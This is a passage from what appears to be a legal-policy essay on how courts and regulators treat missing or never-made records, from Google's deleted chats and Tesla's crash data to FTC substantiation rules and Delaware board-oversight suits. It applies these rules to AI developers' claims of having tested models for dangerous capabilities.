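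Mehta granted none of it. He found Google liable in August 2024 and said he could do so without the presumptions, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge who ruled against Google is 'taken aback' by its efforts*. PYMNTS notes that his ruling on the chats took up three of the opinion's 286 pages. He was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid leaving a paper trail, and he warned that companies that leave preservation to their employees do so at their own risk.

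Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar result in Virginia in April 2025, in the government's case about Google's advertising technology. She wrote that Google's "systematic disregard" of the rules on lost evidence might well deserve sanctions. But the remaining evidence was enough for her to find Google liable for monopolising two markets, so she decided she did not need an adverse inference. Both judges also rejected parts of the government's case about how to define a market or whether Google dominated it. Economic evidence usually matters more to those questions than employees' chats do, and the presumptions that Mehta refused concerned other issues.

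On 30 May 2025, advertisers and publishers suing Google in New York also sought an adverse inference, citing the deleted chats and what they called systematic misuse of attorney-client privilege (MLex (2025), *Advertisers ask US judge to place adverse inference on Google*). Google replied in June that the plaintiffs had not shown that it hid evidence amid the "mountains" of electronic information it had provided (Sawicki (2025), *Google Fights MDL Plaintiffs' Sanctions Bid Over Lost Chats*). An adverse inference instruction could have more effect in a damages case that goes to a jury, because the judge would tell jurors that they may hold the deletion against Google. It would have less effect where the court treats another judge's findings of liability as already settled.

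The inference therefore made no visible difference in the two cases that judges decided alone. The intent requirement helps to explain why. Plaintiffs usually prove intent from surviving records, and those with enough records to show a plan to hide evidence may also have enough to win without the inference. Plaintiffs would need the inference most if a company had deleted everything, including its messages about deleting, but they would then have the most difficulty proving the intent required to obtain it.

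Mehta and Brinkema also treated the adverse inference mainly as an aid to finding facts, the first of Stephen Breyer's two reasons for it. His second reason, deterrence, still applied after the government had won. Google lost on liability in both courts, but neither judgment added a penalty for the deleted chats. A company reading the judgments might conclude that deleting records could help its case and would bring little punishment if it didn't.

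The chats also show that automatic deletion can support an adverse inference only in combination with human choices. A timer that deletes every message after 24 hours removes routine messages as well as evidence of wrongdoing. The loss was suspicious because employees moved sensitive conversations to a place where they knew the timer would delete them.

### The Tesla crash data

Courts almost never learn what a missing record contained. *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) is an exception, because the plaintiffs recovered the data before trial.

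In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a system that controls speed and steering while the driver supervises. He bent down to find a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The Tesla's computer compiled a "snapshot" of what the car's cameras and other systems recorded before the crash.

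Starting in May 2023, the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the crash data. Tesla said it had looked for the crash snapshot under two identifiers, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent it. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, recounts that Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' hacker opposed this because it could overwrite the data, and he worked from a copy instead. Within minutes he found the key data, marked for deletion, and proof that Tesla had received the snapshot moments after the crash. Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along.

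The plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, or at least a ruling that Autopilot was defective. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida refused both in her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). She found Tesla negligent but saw too little evidence that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. She ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering and testing the data. Because the plaintiffs now had the snapshot, she applied the standards for disobeying discovery orders rather than Rule 37(e).

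The snapshot helped both sides. The video the hacker made from it showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, while planning a path straight through Angulo's truck. The plaintiffs used it to argue that the system had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called it "amazingly helpful" because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react. At 62 miles per hour a car covers 170 feet in under two seconds, but a driver watching the road could have seen the danger earlier than the car's software did. If the data had stayed missing and a court had presumed it unfavourable to Tesla, the presumption would have been partly right but would have left out the evidence about the driver.

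The outcome also depended on luck. If the Highway Patrol had thrown the computers away, the plaintiffs would have struggled to show that Tesla had ever received a snapshot, let alone lost one. Tesla's failed search would have looked like good evidence that the record did not exist, even though the search was poor. And even if the plaintiffs had proved that Tesla lost it, a judge who found only negligence could not have imposed an adverse inference under Rule 37(e).

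Jurors can draw their own conclusions without an instruction. *Deleted Data, Juror DQ Heat Up Tesla Fatal Crash Trial* (Bolado, 2025) reports that the jury watched a deposition in which a Tesla engineer could not explain how the data had been permanently deleted or moved. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded $243 million against it. Tesla (2025) asked for a new trial, arguing among other things that the evidence about its data handling had unfairly prejudiced the jury. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla was expected to appeal (Insurance Journal, 2026). Thadani and Siddiqui quote an anonymous person familiar with Tesla's thinking, who believed the data dispute had probably had a "significant impact" on the verdict. This is plausible, but Tesla also has an interest in explaining its loss that way.

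### How often courts impose sanctions

Disputes like these are rare. Emery Lee of the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, studied 131,992 civil cases filed in 19 districts in 2007 and 2008. He reported in 2011 that 209 of them, or roughly one in 630, had motions about lost or destroyed evidence. In 2010, Dan Willoughby, Rose Jones and Gregory Antine collected written federal decisions on sanctions in electronic discovery. Courts had imposed sanctions in 230 of the 401 cases they found, or 57%.

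That 57% probably overstates a typical party's chances, because judges are more likely to write an opinion when the misconduct is serious. It also covers many kinds of discovery failure and sanction, from costs to dismissal. Both counts predate the 2015 amendment, so they cannot show how often judges now find intent to deprive. A law-firm review of one year of decisions under the new rule, Mondaq's *Courts Are Closely Following Amended Rule 37(e)'s Limits on Sanctions*, found that courts were not imposing severe sanctions for negligent loss of records.

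These figures exclude lost records that the other side never noticed were missing. Since 2008, Google had been deleting chats after 24 hours, but the Play Store plaintiffs did not ask about the shortage of chats until April 2021. The Justice Department said it did not get a full account until January 2023, more than two years after it had sued over search. Google replied that the government should have worked it out sooner.

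### Records that never existed

Rule 37(e) applies to information that existed and that a party then lost. It does not require anyone to create records, and it does not stop a company from deleting the ones it has before litigation is foreseeable. Donato accepted that Google was "perfectly free" to run a messaging service with any retention period it liked, and objected only to what it did once Epic had sued. An AI developer with no reason to expect a lawsuit could therefore set its safety panel's chats to disappear after a day without breaching the rule.

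Rule 37(e) applies only to records that once existed, so it doesn't cover a panel that approves a model on a video call where nobody takes notes. In one document in the Play Store case, a Google employee asked colleagues to move anything sensitive to "Chat/video call". Google later had to answer for the messages of those who chose chat, but the rule didn't cover unrecorded calls, even if the conversation and the reason for moving it were the same.

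A plaintiff can still question the people who were on the call. In England, a developer that failed to call the panel's chair as a witness might face an adverse inference under *Wisniewski*, even though no document had ever existed. The plaintiff would first need some other evidence that the approval never happened. American plaintiffs can depose the chair about what the panel decided, but after several years and many releases the chair may no longer remember.

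## When records were never made: rules that place the burden on the firm

Rule 37(e) does not help when a firm never made a record. In several other fields, lawmakers and courts have dealt with this by making the firm responsible for having the proof. If the firm can't produce it, a court or regulator may hold that against the firm without first asking whether anyone deleted anything.

### Advertising claims

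The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive advertising. Since its 1972 decision in *Pfizer*, a case about a sunburn treatment, it has treated it as unlawful to make a factual claim about a product without a reasonable basis. Under its 1983 policy statement, the advertiser must have that basis before it publishes the claim. The amount of evidence required depends on factors including the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field would expect. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of proof, such as a clinical trial, the advertiser must have at least that proof.

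An advertiser that publishes a claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true, so the FTC does not have to prove the claim false. In court, the advertiser has to show what evidence it relied on, and the FTC then has to prove that this evidence was inadequate. Testing the claim after publication does not cure the violation, although the FTC may consider the result when it decides whether to act and how broad an order to seek.

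In September 2024, the FTC accused DoNotPay, a subscription service advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its chatbot's answers were as good as a human lawyer's. The FTC did not have to find a customer who lost a case because of bad advice. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence.

The FTC can also add a duty to document, as it did in a case the following year. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general-purpose content. The FTC's order, made final in August 2025, requires Workado to have competent and reliable evidence when it makes such a claim, and to keep that evidence.

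Article 12 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005) requires each member state to let its courts or consumer authorities demand evidence for a trader's factual claim, when that is appropriate in the circumstances. If the trader supplies too little evidence or none, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate. Article 12 does not require the evidence to be older than the claim, so a developer that advertised a filter as blocking 99% of malware could run its first proper test after the demand arrived. But a later test would not support the claim "we tested this filter before launch", because it cannot show that an earlier one took place.

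The two systems also differ in who can use them. Only the FTC can enforce its rule. Some American states give their own prosecutors similar rules, but a California appeals court held in *King Bio* (2003) that a private plaintiff suing over false advertising must prove the advertising claim false. In the EU, consumer organisations and competitors can often bring the proceedings in which a court requires the firm to produce the evidence.

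### Wages and hiring

In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers at a Michigan pottery sued for unpaid time, including the minutes between clocking in and starting work. A federal statute required the employer to record hours worked, but the employer's time-clock records did not show how long people had worked. The US Supreme Court held that workers who prove they did some unpaid work need only enough evidence of the amount to support a "just and reasonable inference". The employer must then produce precise figures or show that the workers' estimate is unreasonable. If it can do neither, the court may award approximate damages.

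The Supreme Court applied the rule again in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Tyson had not recorded how long workers at an Iowa pork plant spent putting on and taking off protective gear. The workers' expert timed 744 videotaped observations and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in some departments and about 21 in another. Tyson did not call its own expert to challenge those averages, and the Court upheld an award of about $2.9 million to a group of more than 3,000 workers.

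The *Mt. Clemens* rule helps a worker prove the amount of unpaid work only after the worker has proved that some work went unpaid. A similar rule for AI testing could help someone estimate how many required tests a developer had skipped, but that person would first have to show that the developer had skipped at least one.

American discrimination law went further by allowing an inference about whether a problem existed at all. In 1978, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, adopted guidelines on how employers select staff. Under these guidelines, a selection procedure generally has an "adverse impact" if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. If an employer hires 30 of 100 male applicants and 15 of 100 female applicants, the women's rate is half the men's. This calculation is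 impossible if the employer never recorded its applicants' sex.

Under the federal guidelines on employee selection, agencies "may draw an inference of adverse impact" when an employer has not kept the required data, but only if the employer also has too few people from a group in that job compared with the relevant labour market (29 CFR 1607.4(D); EEOC, 2024). For example, if women make up 40% of qualified local workers but 10% of the employer's staff in the job, the low share and the missing data together justify the inference. The employer could respond with applicant data from another source, or accept the inference and show that its procedure was a valid test of ability to do the job. The guidelines apply to any selection procedure, including software that ranks job applicants.

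The second condition makes the rule more accurate, because a careless employer with a representative workforce does not trigger it. It also makes the rule miss an employer whose workforce looks representative only because many more women than men applied.

The rule is now being withdrawn. It never bound firms as a statute does, because the EEOC can issue binding regulations under Title VII, the main employment discrimination statute, only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting (EEOC, 2026). The federal personnel office, OPM, cited a Justice Department opinion of 9 June 2026 that called the guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional. The Department of Labor's rules for federal contractors contained an identical inference, and *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* removed those rules from 26 October.

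On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind its selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The inference from missing records is in the same paragraph as the four-fifths rule and will presumably go with it. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency had planned for the change to take effect in January 2027 and put the recordkeeping requirements on a separate, slower track. Employers may therefore still have to keep the data for a while after the inference is gone. Title VII has not changed, so workers can still sue, but they will have to prove adverse impact without the inference.

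### Undocumented audit work

California has the clearest rule for disputes about whether someone performed a test. The legislature passed it in 2002, after Enron had collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had shredded documents. Section 5097 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires accountants to document an audit well enough for an experienced outsider to understand what they did and when, what they found, and who performed and reviewed the work.

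If the file does not show a procedure, the law presumes that the accountant did not perform it. The presumption is rebuttable, but it shifts the burden of proof to the accountant, who must show that the work more likely than not took place. Suppose an auditor says that she wrote to a company's twenty largest customers to confirm what they owed, but her file contains no letters or replies. The presumption applies even without proof that she threw any away. She could rebut it with copies from the customers, and perhaps with convincing testimony from a colleague.

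The presumption covers only the undocumented parts of the audit. An auditor who documented nineteen procedures and forgot to document the twentieth still gets credit for the nineteen. This keeps the penalty roughly in proportion to the missing evidence, unlike the assumption about the jewel in *Armory*.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the US regulator for audits of public companies, has a related standard that is stricter about how an auditor can answer for missing records. An auditor whose file is incomplete must have other persuasive evidence that the work was done, and an oral explanation alone is not enough. This restriction matters because the people offering the explanation are usually those with the most to lose. But it can be unfair to an honest auditor whose only other evidence is a colleague's memory.

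Both rules work because the auditing profession has settled expectations about what belongs in a file. An outsider who finds no confirmation letters knows they should be there. Dangerous-capability testing is newer and less standardized, so a legislature that adopted California's rule for it would first have to specify what a test record must contain.

### Product liability in the European Union

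The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers software, including AI. It lets people claim compensation for injury, for damage to property they don't use exclusively for work, and for lost or corrupted data. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction moved the starting point by a day, so the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026.

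Suppose software controlling an insulin pump gives a patient an overdose. Ordinarily the patient must prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", within limits that protect trade secrets and keep the request proportionate. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling material into a new document. Reed Smith notes that this is a significant change in countries with limited discovery, and that many of them do not protect communications with in-house lawyers.

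Article 10 then gives the patient several routes to a presumption:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence it had to disclose | The pump was defective |
| The pump broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The pump was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during normal use caused the damage | The pump was defective |
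| The pump was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, in particular because of technical complexity, but a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by producing pump logs showing that the software delivered the correct dose and that somebody had overridden it.

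These rules deal much better with a hidden test report than with a test nobody ran. A manufacturer that never tested the software has no report at its disposal, so it has not obviously failed to disclose anything. The patient would have a better argument if a safety law had required the test, because breaking a mandatory requirement is enough to create a presumption. She might also argue that the software is too complex for her to explain the failure. According to the directive's recitals, its introductory explanations, a claimant need not explain how an AI system's characteristics make causation harder to prove. But she must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. How judges will treat a missing test is an open question, and Wolf Theiss expects court decisions on the new rules to take some time (*EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026*, 2026).

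Member states had to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. When Reed Smith reviewed their progress that August, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve others had draft laws, seven had taken only early steps, and five had made no publicly known progress. Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands were the furthest along of the twelve. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, though national judges must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

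The national versions may also differ on when proof counts as excessively difficult. Finland and Sweden proposed wording that could make this easier to show, and Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows such variation. An injured person's chances could therefore depend on where she sues, at least until the EU's Court of Justice settles the question.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for fault-based claims. If a company disobeyed a court order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk AI system, the court would have presumed that the company had breached a relevant duty of care. Because this presumption concerned the company's conduct, it would have been closer than a presumption of defect to the question of whether a developer followed its safety process. But the order could cover only evidence the company had, so this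 rule too would not have covered tests that nobody ran. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) notes that the proposal had failed by early 2025. The Commission withdrew it because it saw no prospect of agreement.

### Works used to train AI

A novelist who suspects that a developer trained a model on her book cannot inspect the training data. Michel Fraysse quotes two French specialists who consider it "virtually impossible" for rights holders to prove such use because the algorithms are opaque.

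Laure Darcos, a French senator, introduced a bill in December 2025 to change who has to prove whether an AI provider used a protected work. Under the text quoted by Music Business Worldwide, a court would presume that the provider used the work if an indication from the system's development, deployment or output "makes such use plausible". If a chatbot recited three pages of a novel on request, the novelist could use that output to trigger the presumption, and the provider would have to prove that it had not used the book.

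Under the French bill, missing documentation does not trigger the burden on the provider, but the provider's ability to meet that burden would depend largely on its documentation. The British Copyright Council's *Rightsholders gain a significantly stronger litigation position* concludes that developers would need to be able to trace their whole dataset and show how they sourced and processed it. Even a perfect index of the dataset might not settle the dispute, because reviews and fan sites quote famous passages. A developer could prove that it never held a copy of a novel and still have trained its model on passages from it.

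The presumption also covers only use, not infringement, so the provider could still argue that it used the book lawfully, for example under the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining. Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026) stresses that the bill creates no new intellectual property right and changes only the rules of evidence.

*Presumption of AI Use of Protected Works* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that France's Council of State, which advises on draft laws, gave the bill a generally favourable opinion on 19 March 2026. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April. On 12 May the leaders of the National Assembly's political groups left it off the June timetable, and ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly* (2026) describes the presumption as "in suspense". The presumption was still a proposal in July, when Dreyfus published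 its analysis. Meanwhile, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires some transparency about training data but leaves the burden of proof with rights holders.

Other proposals tie the presumption more directly to the developer's records. A 2025 draft report by Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, proposed a presumption of use when a developer failed to meet its transparency duties. Parliament's reports of this kind are not binding. In the United States, the TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work subpoena the developer's training records. If the developer failed to comply, a court would presume, subject to rebuttal, that it had copied the work. Senator Peter Welch introduced the bill in 2024 and again in 2025, but it has not become law.

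### Documentation as a defence

Legislators can also reward firms for keeping records. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, offers a defence to companies that can show they follow the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST. Patrick Meson, a lawyer at the bank Société Générale, notes in *The Documentation Paradox* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that only a company that kept the paperwork can use this defence.

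The statute is narrower than that description. The defence protects a company that discovers its own violation either through an internal review, while substantially complying with NIST's framework for generative AI or a comparable one, or through testing, including attempts to make its own system misbehave. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. It mainly prohibits certain intentional uses of AI, such as developing a system to encourage self-harm or unlawfully discriminate.

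A defence gives less leverage over a company that keeps no records than California's audit rule does. The California rule leaves an accountant who didn't document a procedure worse off than if the rule didn't exist. A company without records only loses a possible defence under the Texas Act, and the attorney general must still prove the violation. A company that doesn't expect to be sued has little reason to qualify for the defence.

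One practical advantage of the defence, however, is that it gives companies a reason to look for their own problems, whereas a company facing a presumption mainly needs proof that it carried out the required steps. The protection for violations found through testing is useful in an industry where companies worry that a bad test result will later be used against them in court.

### A claim to have tested for dangerous capabilities

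Suppose a developer announces, "We tested this model for dangerous capabilities before release." Someone later asks for the results, but the developer has none, and nobody can show that it deleted anything.

| Rule | Would it reach the claim today? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| FTC substantiation | Yes, if the claim matters to customers' decisions | The FTC must choose to act |
| Article 12 of the EU consumer directive | Yes, if the claim is part of marketing to consumers | A national court or authority must demand the evidence |
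| EU Product Liability Directive | Only after an injury or other covered damage | The court presumes a defect, and a test that never happened left no report to disclose |
| *Mt. Clemens* | No | It concerns hours of work |
| EEOC inference | No | It concerns hiring, and is being rescinded |
| California's audit presumption | No | It applies to accountants |
| French training-data bill | No | It concerns copyrighted works and is not law |
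| Texas defence | Only as a shield in a case under the Texas Act | It creates no presumption against the developer |

The FTC's rule fits best. The announcement refers to testing, so the developer needed evidence of that testing when it published the claim. The FTC would not have to prove that the model was dangerous, or even that no employee had ever tried a dangerous prompt.

The developer could still dispute what it had promised, because even an afternoon of questions about explosives is a test of some kind, and "dangerous capabilities" has no fixed legal meaning. The FTC would have to establish how customers understood the words and what experts consider adequate testing. A claim such as "independent biologists tested version 4.2 for two weeks" would be much easier to enforce. The developer might also argue that the sentence came from a technical report for researchers and was not meant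 to sell anything, but that argument would be weaker if its sales staff sent the report to customers.

Enforcement is uncertain for another reason. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service, partly because it considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation. The Rytr case was not about missing tests, and the orders against DoNotPay and Workado show that the agency can still act. But a developer can reasonably guess that the FTC will not prioritize cases about undocumented safety tests.

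A legislature that wanted a more dependable rule could adapt California's. If a developer's file did not show which version of a model was tested, how, when and with what result, a court would presume that the test did not take place. The developer could rebut this with raw outputs, computing bills or messages from the time. Some frontier AI laws already require developers to keep records, but without a presumption, the person challenging the developer would still have to prove that no test took place.

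The legislature could also borrow the EEOC's second condition, so that a court would draw the inference only if there was another sign of trouble, for instance if users found a dangerous capability within days of release and any serious test should have revealed it. This would protect some honest developers who kept poor records. But a developer could also skip testing and escape the inference because its model happened to be harmless, so the condition suits a rule meant to prevent harm better than one meant to keep developers' claims truthful.

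### The case against such presumptions

A presumption will sometimes be wrong. In the earlier example of 1,000 claimed approvals, 316 had no record even with careful panels and good searches, and 116 of those were real. A court that presumed all 316 false would misjudge 37% of them.

Letting firms rebut the presumption reduces the error. If half of the 116 firms could prove their approvals from emails or computing bills, and none of the other 200 could fake such proof, 258 claims would remain and the court would be wrong in about 22% of them. A duty to document would reduce the error further by getting firms to record more of their real approvals. This supports making clear what the duty requires before attaching a presumption to it. Applying the presumption to tests run before the duty existed would punish many developers for following what was then normal practice.

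American constitutional law imposes a loose limit of the same kind. The Supreme Court held in *Turnipseed* (1910) that a civil presumption needs "some rational connection" between the fact proved and the fact presumed. If developers ordinarily keep test logs, a missing log has an obvious connection to the presumed fact that the test was never run. The connection would be much weaker if a legislature presumed from the missing log that the model had caused a particular injury.

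The second objection is cost. The EEOC's annual workforce reports took employers an estimated 5.2 million hours and $273 million a year, according to National Law Review, and the agency cited that burden in proposing to end them. Those reports carried no presumption, so the figures don't measure what a presumption would add, but they do show that a modest form becomes expensive when thousands of companies must complete it. The EEOC voted to end the reports on 8 December 2026. Its only Democratic commissioner, Kalpana Kotagal, replied, "Erasing data won't erase discrimination. It will make it harder to prove," according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

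The cost of documenting AI depends heavily on what is being documented. Computers can automatically log the questions and answers in a dangerous-capability test, so keeping a record should cost little compared with running the test. Proving that one novel is absent from billions of training documents is harder, especially for a developer that bought part of its data or built on another company's model. The central concern of *C'est Presumé*, the International Center for Law & Economics' critique of the French bill, is that a plausible indication would be enough to shift the burden. A large developer could afford to answer many such claims, but a small one might settle even those it could win.

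Legislators can exempt small firms or set a lighter standard for them, as several AI laws do. An exemption makes sense for dangerous-capability testing if only the largest developers build the most capable models. It makes less sense for product liability, since a patient injured by an insulin pump has just as much trouble proving a software defect when the manufacturer is small.

Keeping records also exposes a company to lawsuits. Meson warns that AI note-taking tools now produce transcripts and summaries that contradict the official minutes, and that opponents can demand all of them in discovery. He recommends keeping fewer records where the law allows. A presumption would change that calculation, because a missing test record would also count against the company. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety documentation can lower a responsible developer's liability. Part of their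 evidence is research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers agreed that good governance records could help an operator. Those views are relevant, but they are not data on how AI developers fare in court. Documentation should help a developer whose tests were sound, unless the tests revealed a danger that the developer ignored, in which case the records would be the plaintiff's best evidence.

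The objection about paperwork for show is harder to answer. If an empty file can make a developer lose a lawsuit, its staff have a reason to fill the file, even without doing careful work. Kierans and colleagues describe research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, where operators and officials kept up formal compliance procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts. Their warning about superficial compliance carries some weight because they favour more documentation themselves.

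Staff would also have more reason to forge records. Suppose careful panels record 95% of real approvals, and staff forge records for 40% of the approvals that never happened. With the same starting odds of 4 to 1, finding a record would raise the chance that the approval was real only from 80% to about 90%. Legislators can make forgery harder by requiring raw logs and computing bills instead of signed forms, and by having an outsider hold a copy from the day of the test. Neither measure would expose a weak test that was really run, because its logs would be authentic. An expert would have to read them and judge whether the questions were hard enough.

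A firm can also avoid the FTC's rule and Article 12 by making no claim. If a firm has to prove the statement "we tested this model" only when it makes it, a cautious lawyer will advise saying nothing, and the public will learn less than before. Jin and colleagues' experiment suggests that many customers would not be suspicious enough of the silence. Legislators can prevent this by requiring the test itself, as California does for auditors, who cannot avoid the presumption by leaving a required procedure out of their marketing.

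## Shareholder inspection and the inference from absent board minutes

A company's directors must monitor its main risks even if the company makes no public claims about safety. Shareholders of a Delaware corporation can check whether the directors did so by using Section 220 of Delaware's General Corporation Law to demand the board's minutes and papers. If these show no sign that the board monitored a central risk, a shareholder can then sue the directors on the company's behalf and ask the court to infer that no monitoring took place.

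In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's corporate cases, reasoned that if a company would be expected to have a document had some event happened, and it does not produce one, the judge may infer that the event did not happen. The inference doesn't require anyone to have destroyed or hidden a record. Grossman and Milgrom reasoned about silence in much the same way. A company facing a lawsuit has every reason to hand over minutes that show its directors at work.

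### The duty of oversight

The duty comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that lost about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure they receive information about the company's legal compliance. The Delaware Supreme Court adopted his approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach the duty if they set up no reporting system at all or consciously ignore the one they have. Either breach requires bad faith, so gross carelessness is not enough. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

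Missing minutes are most useful for showing that no reporting system existed. The leading example is a case about ice cream.

### Blue Bell's minutes

In 2015, three people died in an outbreak of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, linked to ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, obtained the company's board records. Blue Bell's plants had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. An outside laboratory reported two positive results in the ten days before the board met on 29 January 2014, but the minutes of that meeting mention neither. The first board discussion of listeria that Marchand could find was in February 2015, two days after Blue Bell began recalling products.

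The Court of Chancery dismissed the shareholder's claim because it thought he was really complaining that Blue Bell's monitoring had worked badly. Chief Justice Strine (2019) reversed that decision for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Marchand v. Barnhill*. He relied on the board having no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. He also relied on the minutes, which contained no evidence that managers had passed on the warnings they received and no sign that the board regularly discussed food safety.

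Strine inferred from these absences that Blue Bell had no board-level system for monitoring food safety. He then inferred from the lack of a system that the directors had not made a good-faith effort. It mattered that Blue Bell sold almost nothing but ice cream, which made food safety "essential and mission critical".

The directors replied that Blue Bell had safety manuals, outside audits and government inspections, and that managers regularly briefed them on "operational issues". Strine answered that the manuals and inspections showed only what management was doing. Managers probably mention operations at every company's board meetings, so no board could fail the test if such briefings were enough.

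Minutes are summaries that leave out much of what directors say, as company lawyers often point out, so the absence of a topic from one meeting's minutes is weaker evidence than its absence over a long period. If a board discusses safety at every meeting but the minutes mention it only 30% of the time, the chance that ten meetings in a row leave no trace is under 3%, provided the omissions are independent. They may not be, since one company secretary with a terse style could cause all ten. At Blue Bell, however, the minutes for September 2014 recorded that a sanitation audit "went well", and a terse style does not easily explain why the minutes included good news about hygiene but left out bad news. Even the briefest minutes would also show a safety committee or a standing agenda item.

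Strine drew this inference on a motion to dismiss, when a judge has to accept the specific facts in the complaint and draw every reasonable inference in the plaintiff's favour. Marchand won only the right to discovery "to prove out his claim", and at trial he would still have had to prove bad faith. The case settled in 2020 for $60 million, so no court decided whether the directors had failed in their duty.

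### Boeing before and after it had a safety committee

Boeing's shareholders made a similar argument after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In September 2021, Judge Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery let their claim proceed. The absences before the second crash resembled Blue Bell's: no board committee was responsible for aeroplane safety, the board set aside no regular time for it, and management did not have to report on it. Zurn also had evidence suggesting that the directors knew what they should have been doing, because Boeing had publicly exaggerated the board's response to the first crash.

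Boeing's board set up an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, after the second crash. The case settled for a $237.5 million payment to Boeing and reforms that included new requirements for safety reporting to the board and that committee. The law firm Weil (2021) advised directors that, for litigation purposes, documenting their oversight in a form they could produce under Section 220 was perhaps even more important than the oversight itself.

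The new records soon mattered. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts for a repair, but they didn't record the removal or put the bolts back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case that August.

This time the board's papers showed that directors had discussed safety at every meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Because the records had no gap, the shareholders argued that the reports in them were warnings the board had ignored, and listed them over 95 pages of their complaint. Zurn found that many described ordinary business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce, and that others had nothing to do with the missing bolts. In one report that came closer, directors learned that efforts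 to stop workers wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete had not yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn read it as a sign that management was working on the problem and that the board did not need to step in.

Her opinion contains the best case for keeping successful oversight suits rare. A judge who knows about an accident will find warnings of it in almost any large file, and the directors' lawyers had a point when they wrote that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". If plaintiffs could use thorough reports to show disloyalty, boards would have a reason to ask for fewer of them.

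That argument protects directors who tried, but also limits what a shareholder can learn from their minutes. Boeing's board records were good evidence that the directors were paying attention to safety, but a shareholder could not tell from them whether anyone in the factory had put the bolts back.

### The closed list of records

Delaware narrowed Section 220 in March 2025 through a statute known as SB 21. Courts had previously been willing to order companies to hand over emails when the formal papers left gaps. In *New Day, New Rules*, Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello give the corporate bar's reason for the change, which is that demands had become long fights over emails and texts, much like discovery in a full lawsuit.

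The statute now defines "books and records" as nine categories of formal documents, including minutes of board and committee meetings, materials given to the board, annual financial statements and communications to shareholders. Emails and chats are not on the list. A shareholder can still get other material, but the burden is heavier the further that material is from the listed categories.

| What the shareholder wants | What the shareholder must show |
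|---|---|
| Formal records on the list | A sworn demand in good faith, a proper purpose, and a specific link between the records and that purpose |
| A substitute for missing minutes, financial statements and certain other listed records | The same, and that the substitute is "necessary and essential" to the purpose |
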